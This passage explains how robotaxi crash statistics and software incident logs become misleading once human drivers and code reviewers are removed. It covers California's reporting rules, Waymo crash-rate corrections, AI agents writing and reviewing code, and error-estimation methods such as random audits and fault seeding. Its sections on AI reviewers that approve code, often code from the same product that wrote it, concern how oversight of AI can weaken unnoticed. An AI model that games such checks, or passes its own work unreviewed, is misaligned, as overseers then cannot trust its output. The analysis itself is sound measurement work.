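California dropped disengagement reports in rules it adopted in April 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the tests, wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that drivers often disengage for routine or precautionary reasons, so the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Manufacturers had made the same argument and had collectively opposed expanding the reports. The DMV's objection applies even when a driver is present, so it is separate from the problem that driverless cars have no driver to disengage. Both problems are good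 reasons not to rely on disengagement counts.

### Which of the new measures still need a test driver?

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilisations and hard braking among the new measures. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* contains the detailed rules for testing. The new reports differ in how much they depend on a person in the car:

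| Measure | How it comes to light | Applies with a test driver | Applies without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | The test driver takes over | Yes | No |
| Immobilisations | The car stops and someone has to move it | No | Yes |
| Hard braking | The car's own data | Yes | Yes |
| Collisions | The car's data, or the people involved | Yes | Yes |
| Police notices | An officer sees a traffic violation | Yes | Yes |

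When a test driver is present, companies report system failures instead of disengagements, but the count still depends on the driver. A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the software from driving reliably. The company has to report it only if the driver took over in response, but must then do so even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. If the driver fails to notice a malfunction and the car gets through a junction anyway, the company does not have to report it. It is also unclear whether a company would report a case in which all the equipment worked but the software misjudged a cyclist's speed.

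Once a company removes the driver, it instead reports immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it, on the spot or remotely. The company must report how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks. A car stopped in a traffic lane is hard to overlook, so counting immobilisations does not require a safety driver. However, the count misses cars that kept going when they should have stopped, and a company could reduce its immobilisations by making its software less cautious.

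The California DMV makes the same switch when companies apply to offer a service to the public. Under its *Order to Adopt*, applicants whose cars need a person ready to take over report system failures, and applicants whose cars do not report immobilisations. A regulator therefore cannot combine the two series to see whether a company's cars became safer or more dangerous after the company removed the driver.

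Hard braking is more promising for that comparison because companies report it by the same rule in both periods. The rule covers each time the software slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, braking at over 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The car's data show this whether or not anyone is inside. However, a test driver may brake before the software does, which would keep the event out of the count, so the count could rise after the driver leaves even if the software is no worse. Hard braking can also be the right response to a child running into the road, and a car that fails to detect the child will not brake at all. The California DMV raised its original threshold partly because reports of harmless manoeuvres could mislead the public.

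Since July 2026, police officers in California have also been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law. An officer at a junction will see a car run a red light whether or not the software or the company detects it, so the notices pass the test of independence. But the number of notices will depend on how many officers are watching, which can vary a lot.

### Robotaxis report more of their crashes than people do

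Crash counts depend less on the safety driver than disengagement counts do, because the other driver, a passenger or the police may report a crash. Automation has probably also improved crash detection, since a robotaxi's cameras and other sensors can record even a light contact, while a person who scrapes a parked car may drive away without telling anyone. California requires companies to keep the sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision for three years.

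Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has also required US companies to report crashes that occur while a car is driving itself or within 30 seconds afterwards. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) notes that at first the rule covered any physical contact. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold to something closer to what people report to the police. An analyst comparing the two periods would first have to remove the minor crashes from the earlier one.

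People report far fewer of their crashes than robotaxi companies do. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes in the United States go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where Teoh works. Comparing reports directly would therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 455 crashes between 2021 and 2024 involving driverless cars from Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company. These cars drove about 50 million miles, so they had about 9 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles.

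### Two ways to correct for unreported crashes

Researchers can correct the comparison by adding to the human count or by removing minor crashes from the robotaxi count. Waymo's own researchers have mainly done the first. Kusano and colleagues published peer-reviewed comparisons in 2024 and 2025, the later one covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They add an estimate of unreported crashes to the number in police records. If a third of injury crashes go unreported, for example, every 100 in police records represent 150 actual crashes.

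The correction favours the robotaxis, so its accuracy matters. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues found that over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Even if the first result depended on raising the human count by half, the reduction without that correction would still be about 70%. According to Jang's summary, the 2025 comparison separated crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

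Teoh and colleagues point out that this method assumes that the crashes people fail to report resemble the minor ones that robotaxi companies report. This is doubtful for the slightest contacts. Doubling the human rate to allow for unreported crashes would give about 8 per million miles, close to the 9 in Waymo's reports, but Waymo's figure includes scrapes so minor that many drivers would not think of them as crashes. Kusano and colleagues therefore also compared crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which people are more likely to report, although there are fewer of these crashes to analyse.

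Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the robotaxi count. They began with 1,692 federal reports from all companies, which covered 977 separate incidents because companies often filed several reports on the same one. After excluding incidents on private property, incidents that were not really crashes and those in which a person was driving, they had 736 crashes with usable descriptions. They read each description and, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. They judged that only 22% of the crashes were, or might have been, worth reporting.

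That left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos. Collision Repair Mag gives the human total as 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles. The Waymos had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Allowing only for chance in a count of 64, the true reduction is probably between about 60% and 76%.

Deciding which crashes to keep adds uncertainty that that range doesn't reflect. Jang had a language model apply a similar standard to the same kind of reports, and it kept 26.8% where the IIHS researchers had kept 21.6%. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, to about 79, its rate would still be 61% lower than the human one. The advantage would disappear only if about 200 of its crashes were ones that a reasonable person would report. The finding that Waymo's rate is lower therefore looks secure, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

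The method may also be unfair to Waymo. A "reasonable person" may report more crashes than people actually do, because a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. But the companies write the crash descriptions, which can omit relevant facts. Jang found that the model excluded 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag had deployed, because the description did not mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this problem by counting every crash with a recorded airbag deployment, but other omissions could have affected their judgements.

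The results also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If the city's police record fewer minor crashes, its human drivers will look safer than they are. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, but that rate is probably based on only two or three crashes, because its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there.

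These comparisons cover only Waymo, because other companies do not publish how far their cars drive without a driver. Teoh and colleagues kept 70 crashes involving other companies' cars but could not calculate rates for them. They also warn that reading every crash description will become impractical as fleets grow. A language model could read them instead, but Jang found that irrelevant changes to a description changed the model's answer about 18% of the time, so its output would also need checking.

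### Outcomes that need less correction

Some outcomes depend on the driver even though they seem not to. Many crash studies treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash. Jang found 791 robotaxi crashes in which only the robotaxi was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Robotaxis are more often stationary when another vehicle hits them, so damage alone would not explain the difference. More likely, a company has to collect a car that cannot resume driving itself, even after a minor knock that a human driver would ignore. A regulator who counted tows would think serious crashes had become more common.

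Injury counts, by contrast, can make the software look like a better driver than it is, because about 52% of driverless crashes happened when the robotaxi was empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Among the more serious crashes that Jang compared, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. For robotaxis with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Fewer injuries are a benefit whatever the cause, but anyone judging whether the software drives better than a person should compare injuries to people outside the car, or adjust for how many people were in it.

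Rear-end crashes can be compared without mileage data, and the comparison is less sensitive to reporting. Each crash has one striking car and one struck car, and the same report describes both. Across all human drivers, the ratio of striking to being struck is therefore 1. Jang found a ratio of 0.12 for driverless cars, which means they struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them. If only half of these crashes reached the federal database, the ratio would stay the same, as long as companies were equally likely to report striking and being struck.

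The ratio could also be low because robotaxis brake abruptly and cause other drivers to hit them, but the IIHS figures make this unlikely to be the main explanation. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. Those two figures imply a ratio of 0.15, close to Jang's result. But both studies use the same federal reports, so any errors in those reports would affect both.

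Insurance claims don't depend on the company reporting its crashes, because a driver whose car a robotaxi has damaged can claim either way. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than among human drivers generally. Against newer cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims miss crashes in which nobody else suffered a loss. People may also be quicker to claim against a large company than against a neighbour, which would make Waymo look worse. Reductions this large despite that possible bias are some of the better evidence that the cars are safer. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports Waymo's own latest figure,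 a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

News reports are also independent of the safety driver, but they are a poor measure of crashes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents in a public database built largely from media coverage with the collisions that companies had to report to California. From 2019 to early 2025, the database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state received as many as 22 reports in a month. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and allowing for delays in news coverage did not raise it to a statistically significant level. Journalists will cover a robotaxi that drags a pedestrian, but most collisions are too minor to interest them, so a month without news stories is weak evidence that there were few crashes.

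## Reading software incident logs when AI writes and reviews the code

A software incident log is a company's list of the failures its engineers chose to treat as incidents. Most entries begin with a customer's complaint or with an alert that monitoring software sends when something measurable goes wrong. An engineer then decides whether the problem is serious enough to declare an incident, assigns it a severity and, after the repair, records a cause. When AI takes over some of the engineers' work, any of these steps can change, and the number of entries can fall even if the software has not become more reliable.

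### From a complaint to a log entry

GitHub, a site where developers store code and combine their changes to it, had an incident on 23 April 2026 that no alert detected. New code ran before GitHub meant to switch it on and combined some customers' changes wrongly, so later changes silently undid earlier ones. *An update on GitHub availability* (GitHub, 2026) reports 2,092 affected changes in 658 projects. The Stack reports that GitHub's chief operating officer put the number at 2,804, about 0.07% of the more than four million changes that customers combined that day.

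GitHub's monitoring missed the error because it checked whether the service was available, and the service stayed up. Engineers learned of the error only because more customers than usual contacted support. *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software engineers, called the event "a frankly embarrassing data integrity incident". IsDown's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), which reproduces the log entry, lists the severity as minor, so a manager who counted only major incidents would have left it out.

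The entry also gives a duration of 1.9 hours, although the error was active from 16:05 to 20:43, more than four and a half hours. *GitHub availability report: April 2026* (GitHub, 2026) similarly lists a problem on 13 April as lasting 39 minutes but describes trouble over 97 minutes. The recorded durations are probably shorter because the clock starts when somebody declares an incident. If so, slower detection does not lengthen the recorded duration, and a company that removes the people who notice problems early could report incidents as short as before.

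After another incident that month, GitHub added automatic monitoring for the type of failure involved. This is good practice, but it means next year's log will include failures that would have gone unrecorded this year.

### Review comments and rollbacks

Before a change reaches users, its author usually opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. In code review, somebody else reads the proposal and can comment, ask for corrections or approve it. A comment that leads the author to correct an error is the closest thing in software to a pharmacist's near-miss report. If a company stops asking people to review changes, it stops receiving those comments, whether or not the number of errors changes.

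Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) report in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that Vercel, a company that hosts websites, used to require a person to approve every pull request in one of its biggest projects, which gets more than 400 a week. An AI system now reviews and merges 58% of them without a person, and the average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9. Before the change, Vercel had found that people approved over half of the pull requests without a comment and 18% in under five minutes, and it concluded that most reviews were not catching anything.

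That is a reasonable argument for automating the reviews, but the silent approvals may mean either that the changes contained few errors or that the reviewers did not read them closely. Google Cloud says its own developers began to click "Approve" reflexively when AI tools sent them a constant stream of small requests. Vercel would have to carefully review a sample of the silently approved changes again to find out which explanation is right.

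AI reviewers leave comments too, so the total number of review comments may rise after people stop reviewing. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 98 pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed and that developers then closed without merging. In 59 of them, at most 30% of the comments concerned crashes, security, design or other substantive issues. The study identified such comments partly by keyword, which is crude, and abandoned pull requests may attract worse comments than others. But it also cites an earlier analysis in which developers acted on 60% of comments from people and at most 19.2% of those from AI tools. A company that switches from human to AI reviewers therefore cannot treat their comments as one series.

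Errors that pass review can still show up after release. The change failure rate is the share of releases that cause a failure the team has to repair, for instance by restoring the previous version. Many companies use automatic rollback, in which software monitors errors after a release and restores the previous version if they become too frequent.

Some teams now rely on gradual release more than on review. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers at Rootly, which makes incident-management software, regard it as the real review. They switch a new feature on for their own team, then for a handful of customers, then for 10% and finally for everyone. If a feature fails at the second step, an engineer can switch it off within minutes and may see no reason to declare an incident.

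Suppose that a team releases 200 changes a month, that 10 of them cause a failure, and that engineers declare an incident each time. The team then adopts AI coding agents, which are systems that write code and open pull requests themselves, along with automatic rollback. It releases five times as many changes, and the same share of them fail:

| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes released | 200 | 1,000 |
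| Changes that cause a failure | 10 | 50 |
| Failures ended by a rollback, with no incident declared | 0 | 30 |
| Failures repaired by an agent, with no incident declared | 0 | 10 |
| Incidents declared | 10 | 10 |
| Incidents per change released | 5% | 1% |

The changes fail as often as before, and users meet five times as many failures, but a manager who divides incidents by releases would think the changes had become five times safer. Total harm has probably grown less than fivefold, because a rollback can end a failure in minutes, so the team is right to use rollbacks. But it should count them from the records of its release software, since the usual definition of the change failure rate includes them. The team's incident log has no record of what the agent did in its 10 repairs, though the agent's provider may have one (a later section covers such monitoring).

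The fivefold rise in changes is an assumption, but output does grow when teams adopt AI. *Agentic Code Review* cites data from Faros AI, which sells engineering metrics, on 22,000 developers whose teams moved from low to high use of AI. They merged considerably more pull requests, and code churn (roughly the amount of code that developers soon rewrite or delete) rose by 861%. When output grows this quickly, a team needs to track total failures as well as failures per change.

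### How much agent-written code anyone reviews

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular public GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Of the 12,975 with a review, 58.8% had been reviewed only by AI.

These figures suggest that developers wave agents' code through, but they partly reflect which projects use agents. Duma and colleagues also looked at the projects for which they had both agent-written and human-written pull requests. Agents' work there was slightly more likely to have a recorded review than people's:

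| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, projects with both | Human-written, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Subtracting the second column from the first shows that in the remaining projects, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Many of those projects may have reviewed few changes even before they used agents. A company that wants to know whether agents have weakened its reviews should therefore compare agents' and people's changes within the same project, as the last two columns do.

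"No recorded review" also includes changes that a person read and approved without comment, because Duma and colleagues could not distinguish these from changes that nobody read. Other researchers have understated the share without recorded human review by citing it as 61.4%. The correct figure is 84%, which includes the pull requests that only AI reviewed.

Counting every human comment as a sign of oversight would overestimate how closely people were reading the agents' code. In the projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's changes. If these and similar commands to automated systems are excluded, people left about 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. These figures still include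 remarks such as "thanks".

When AI reviews AI-written code, the reviewer is usually the product that wrote it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests across GitHub and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. This is a minimum, because they could count only reviews with an identifiable signature. In 84% of the reviewed pull requests, at least one review came from the product that had opened the pull request. A product may well overlook the same kinds of error in review that it makes when writing code. If so, its lack of comments is weaker evidence that the code is sound than a different product's would be. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not measure how many errors either kind of review missed.

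### Clean records after AI approval

Companies that let AI approve changes often cite a lack of incidents as evidence that this is safe. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports that the marketing software company Customer.io had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a pilot of just over 100 pull requests, none of which the company had to reverse.

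By the rule of three, Customer.io's record of no incidents in 500 changes is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%, or one in 167. For Intercom the limit is about 3%. Both limits assume that someone would have noticed and recorded every failure. If one human-approved change in 500 normally caused an incident, Customer.io would have had a 37% chance of a clean record without any improvement in safety. The results do rule out a disastrous rate, such as one incident in every ten changes, which may be all that a pilot can be expected to do.

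Meta has far more data. According to *RADAR*, an explanation of a paper on Meta's system for approving changes automatically, the system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Meta later reversed these at one-thirteenth the normal rate, and they caused incidents at one-fiftieth the normal rate. Differences that large across so many changes cannot be due to chance.

Selection can explain why these changes cause few incidents. A change skips human review only if it passes fixed rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer, and the rest go to people. Changes that look this safe would probably have caused few incidents under human review too. The figures are good evidence that the system can pick out low-risk changes, which is its main purpose, but they do not show that it finds errors as well as a person would. Meta could test that by sending a random share of the qualifying changes to human reviewers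 and comparing later incidents in the two groups.

### Follow-up fixes

Even if nobody declares an incident, a later fix may show that there was an error. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) used such fixes to compare code written by agents and by people. For each merged pull request, they looked for a later one in the same project, within 30 days, that developers had classified as a fix and that changed at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether the later change corrected the earlier one. A researcher rechecked a sample of the model's positive judgements and found that 90% were right for both agents' and people's code.

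By this measure, 3.7% of agents' merges needed a fix (74 of 2,012), compared with 2.3% of people's (95 of 4,063). Among merges within the same project, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The data are consistent with odds anywhere from 10% higher to more than twice as high.

Counting follow-up fixes still misses errors that nobody notices. Suppose that 5% of merges contain an error, whether a person or an agent writes them. If developers found and fixed 47% of people's errors and 74% of agents' errors within 30 days, the study would have produced the same 2.3% and 3.7%. Developers might find a larger share of agents' errors because they distrust the code and test it harder. They might instead find a smaller share because nobody has read the code, in which case the real gap would be wider than the measured one.

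Takerngsaksiri and colleagues describe their rates as minimums because they could not see fixes that altered only other files or that arrived after 30 days. Errors can go unnoticed for much longer than that. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix, released by Microsoft in July 2026, that contained an error that made servers stop responding under a certain kind of load. The error was in use worldwide for more than three months before it contributed to a major outage in November. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, so delays like this can happen whoever wrote the code. Because of such delays, having few incidents in the first quarter after a company automates its reviews is weak evidence about the code it merged in that quarter.

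The agent that wrote the faulty code also opened 69.6% of the 263 fixes to agents' merges. People opened 27.4%, and other agents or automated accounts opened the rest. A developer may have noticed the problem and told the agent to repair it, so the 69.6% figure does not show that agents found most of their own errors. Whoever finds the error, the repair can happen entirely in pull requests, without anyone opening the incident log.

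The study also found that, within a project, an agent's merge with ten times as many review comments and other review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Difficult changes probably attract more review and contain more errors, and reviewers may spot problems that they leave for a later pull request. A company that looked only at this association might conclude that it should review less.

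*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reached a different result. It compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in Python projects. Agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Researchers usually identify the change that introduced a bug by working backwards from a later fix. If this study did the same, its measure also depends on detection. Together, the two studies suggest that any difference was modest and varied with the projects and the method. The code in the first study dates from December 2024 to July 2025 and the data in the second end in November 2025, so neither provides much evidence about the agents that companies use now.

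Using the same detector before and after a change avoids part of the problem. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran the same code-scanning program with the same settings on projects just before and just after 1,210 merges in which agents had fixed bugs. The program found new problems in 190 of the merges (16%). Most of the problems were code that would be hard to maintain, but 48 were likely bugs, and the program rated 41 of those at its highest severity level. The most common was calling a function with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program.

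The scanner's output did not depend on whether anyone had reviewed the change or complained about it, so a company could use the same method to compare code from before and after it removed human reviewers. Cynthia and colleagues had no human-written code for comparison. A scanner also detects only the patterns in its rules, and it stops being an independent measure once agents run it before opening a pull request. The agents would correct whatever it flags, so its count would fall to near zero while other kinds of errors remained.

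### Who decides that AI was the cause?

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a finding that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. A company with one such outage counts the same as a company with fifty, and the figure includes no comparison with outages from human-written code. It also depends on someone at each company deciding that AI was the cause, which can be disputed.

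In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week. In the longest, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The first version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. According to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, the meeting notes also listed the use of AI tools whose safeguards were not yet fully established as a contributing factor.

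Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's mistake affect more than it should have.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The briefing document referred to a pattern over several months, and Amazon's reply covered one week. Amazon also chose narrow categories. An investigator could reasonably attribute the wiki incident to bad advice from an AI tool, an outdated document, an engineer who did not check, or a missing safeguard. The distinction between AI that writes bad code and AI that gives bad advice, which Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, mocked, affects the count. By Amazon's own account,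 that week contained one incident that involved AI and none caused by AI-written code.

Outsiders who keep their own incident lists have to choose between such accounts. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents that draws on news coverage. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) lists the outages as AI incidents and attributes them to inadequate review of AI-generated code. It also includes AWS, Amazon's cloud service, though Amazon says AWS was not involved. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. A researcher counting incidents caused by AI-written code would add at least one based on the OECD's list, but none based on Amazon's statement.

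Amazon has also said that it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company published no data that would let others check this. To support the claim, Amazon would need to record whether AI was involved in each change before anyone knew whether the change would fail, and include cases where an engineer followed AI advice by hand. If investigators ask about AI only after an outage, they won't know how many AI-assisted changes caused no trouble, so they can't calculate a failure rate to compare.

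In an earlier dispute over an AWS outage that the Financial Times had linked to AI tools, Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, according to GeekWire. The outage affected a tool for tracking spending in one of 39 regions. The lack of inquiries fits Amazon's view that the impact was small, but a customer who cannot open a spending report may try again the next day without contacting Amazon. Amazon nevertheless responded to the outage by adding a human check, requiring peer review for access to live systems.

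### Failed requests, and the errors they miss

A company can avoid some of these judgements by measuring what happens to its users. Each time somebody loads a page or pays for an order, their device sends a request to the company's servers, which can record whether it succeeded. A service-level objective is a target for such a measure, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The number of failed requests does not depend on who reviewed the code, whether an engineer declared an incident or what caused the failure, so it passes the test of independence for any error that makes requests fail.

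The failure rate is more informative than whether the company met its target. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a month, and failures rise from 50,000 to 80,000 after AI takes over code review. The service still meets its 99.9% objective, and the incident log may be empty in both months, but users experience 60% more failures. With this many failures, chance is unlikely to explain the rise, though the company would still have to rule out other changes, such as a new feature or a surge in traffic.

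Servers cannot record requests that never reach them. A shopper who cannot load the checkout page will not send a payment request, so a serious outage can produce fewer recorded failures than a mild one. Measurements from outside the company help fill this gap. During Amazon's outage, more than 22,000 people reported a problem to the tracking site Downdetector (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). That count does not depend on Amazon's engineers, although it does depend on how many people bother to report.

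The Pragmatic Engineer cites third-party trackers that put GitHub's reliability at about 90% one month and 86% the next. Over 30 days, 86% would mean roughly 100 hours of downtime, while a 99.9% objective allows 43 minutes. But some trackers may count the whole service as down when a single feature fails, so 86% doesn't necessarily mean that 14% of requests failed.

Counting failed requests also misses errors that produce a wrong result without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. When GitHub combined customers' changes wrongly in April, the requests succeeded. Even if GitHub had counted each of the 2,804 bad results as a failure, they would have made up only 0.07% of that day's total, and a 99.9% objective allows 0.1%. To find such errors, a company has to check the results, for instance by inspecting a random sample of combined changes each day to confirm that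 nothing has disappeared. It can also insert known errors to see whether its checks find them, as the next section explains.

Security flaws are even harder to see in this kind of data, because a server that wrongly shows one customer's records to another has answered the request successfully. The program that Cynthia and colleagues used to scan the merges marked 83 places where the code did something sensitive, such as using weak encryption, and rated 7 of them high-risk. Some may be harmless, and none would necessarily cause a failed request. Companies find flaws like these mostly by searching for them, so the number they record depends on how hard they search and which tools they use. A company that buys a better scanner should also run it on its older code before concluding that its recent code is less secure.

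## Estimating the errors that nobody reported

Companies cannot count the security flaws they have missed, and hospitals cannot count undetected wrong doses, but both can estimate how many there are. They can re-examine a random sample of cases, insert known errors to see how many the check catches, or compare two separate lists of errors. Each method depends on assumptions, and when they are wrong, the estimate usually makes the system look safer than it is.

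### Re-examining a random sample

Suppose that software approves 100,000 drug orders in a year and the hospital wants to know how many contain an error. The hospital picks 2,000 orders at random, and pharmacists examine each one closely, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. They find 8 errors, or 0.4%, which implies about 400 errors in all. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 8 errors. Its 95% interval is about 170 to 790.

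At five minutes an order, a pharmacist needs about 167 hours to audit this sample. If the sample were 8,000 orders with 32 errors, the estimate would still be 400 and the interval would narrow to about 275 to 565, but the audit would take 667 hours.

The auditors will also miss some errors. If they catch 80%, the 8 errors they found represent 10 in the sample and about 500 overall. They can also mistake correct orders for errors, which matters more when errors are rare. If they do this with one correct order in 500, about 4 of their 8 errors will be false alarms, and the real total will be closer to 200. A second pharmacist should therefore confirm each error. The hospital should also mix in some orders that the software rejected, so that the auditors cannot assume the software approved every order they see.

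A hospital that worries most about certain drugs can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the orders into groups and sampling each group separately. Say that 10,000 of the orders are for high-risk drugs such as blood thinners, and that pharmacists examine 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 90,000. They find 20 errors in the first group and 2 in the second:

| Group | Orders | Examined | Errors found | Estimated errors |
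|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk drugs | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Other drugs | 90,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 180 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 22 | 380 |

The hospital has to scale up each group's error count separately before adding them. If it used 22 errors in 2,000 orders as the overall rate, it would estimate 1,100 errors, almost three times too many. In this example, stratifying barely improves the precision of the total, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 2 errors among ordinary drugs. But it gives a much better estimate for the drugs most likely to hurt someone. A simple random sample of 2,000 would have included only about 200 orders for high-risk drugs and about 4 of their errors.

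Many organisations audit only the cases that somebody flagged or disputed. This finds errors efficiently but does not give a reliable estimate of how many there are. Suppose nurses query 500 of the 100,000 approved orders, and pharmacists examine all 500 and find 50 errors. The error rate among queried orders is 10%, far higher than among orders in general, so the hospital cannot apply it to the rest. It cannot treat 50 as the total either, because the other 99,500 orders may contain 350 errors that neither the software nor the nurses noticed. The hospital should still examine the queried orders but leave those reviews out of the random sample's results.

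### Inserting known errors

An audit sample estimates how many errors escaped. Seeded errors, which are errors inserted on purpose, measure how often the check catches them. If a hospital inserts 200 wrong orders and the check stops 130, its catch rate is 65%. If the check also stopped 260 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 400 real errors (260 ÷ 0.65), of which about 140 escaped. Because the measured catch rate is partly due to chance, the number that escaped could be from about 105 to 187.

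This calculation assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the check catches 65% of the seeds but only 50% of real errors, the 260 catches represent 520 real errors, and 260 escaped instead of 140. Seeds are often too easy because people base them on errors they know about, which are usually errors that somebody caught. Amazon's test of MEDIC had this weakness because every past error in it was one that pharmacists had sent back. It is better to include errors that were discovered only because a patient fell ill.

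Airports have used this method for decades under the name threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and after the screener has decided whether to stop the bag, the machine reveals that the threat was fake. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could hardly measure its screeners' catch rate in any other way. For the same reason, airports can't estimate how many real bombs got through, because they would have to divide the number caught by the catch rate, and that calculation is uninformative for a screener who has never caught one.

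The fake images also change the behaviour they measure. People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, and regular fake threats make threats seem less rare. This is good for security, but it means the measured catch rate applies to screening with the fake images switched on. Screeners may also learn to recognise the pictures in the library, which would raise their scores without improving their ability to spot an unfamiliar weapon.

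Software engineers call this practice fault seeding. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed it in the early 1970s to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. Engineers insert known bugs before testing, and if the testers find 65% of these, they have probably found a similar share of the real ones. A modern version, mutation testing, automatically makes small changes to the code, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and records whether the existing tests fail. These bugs are easy to produce by the thousand but are often simpler than the mistakes programmers make.

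A company that lets AI approve code changes could insert bugs into a few proposed changes each week and record how many the AI reviewer approves. Seeding can also reveal failures that produce no error message. If GitHub's engineers had regularly merged test changes with known correct results, they might have discovered the faulty merges of April 2026 before customers complained.

The main difficulty is making sure that the seeded errors do no harm. A seeded tenfold overdose must never reach a patient, and a seeded bug must never reach users, so somebody has to withdraw each one immediately after the check. Hospitals can attach seeded orders to fictitious patients, but pharmacists may recognise these. An AI check is easier to test because a hospital can run it on thousands of wrong orders outside the live system. The hospital should keep those orders from the vendor, because training the software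 on them would raise its score without necessarily improving it.

### Comparing two lists of errors

If two people or systems look for errors separately, the overlap between their lists indicates how many errors both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. For example, they mark and release some fish, then later check what share of a second catch has marks.

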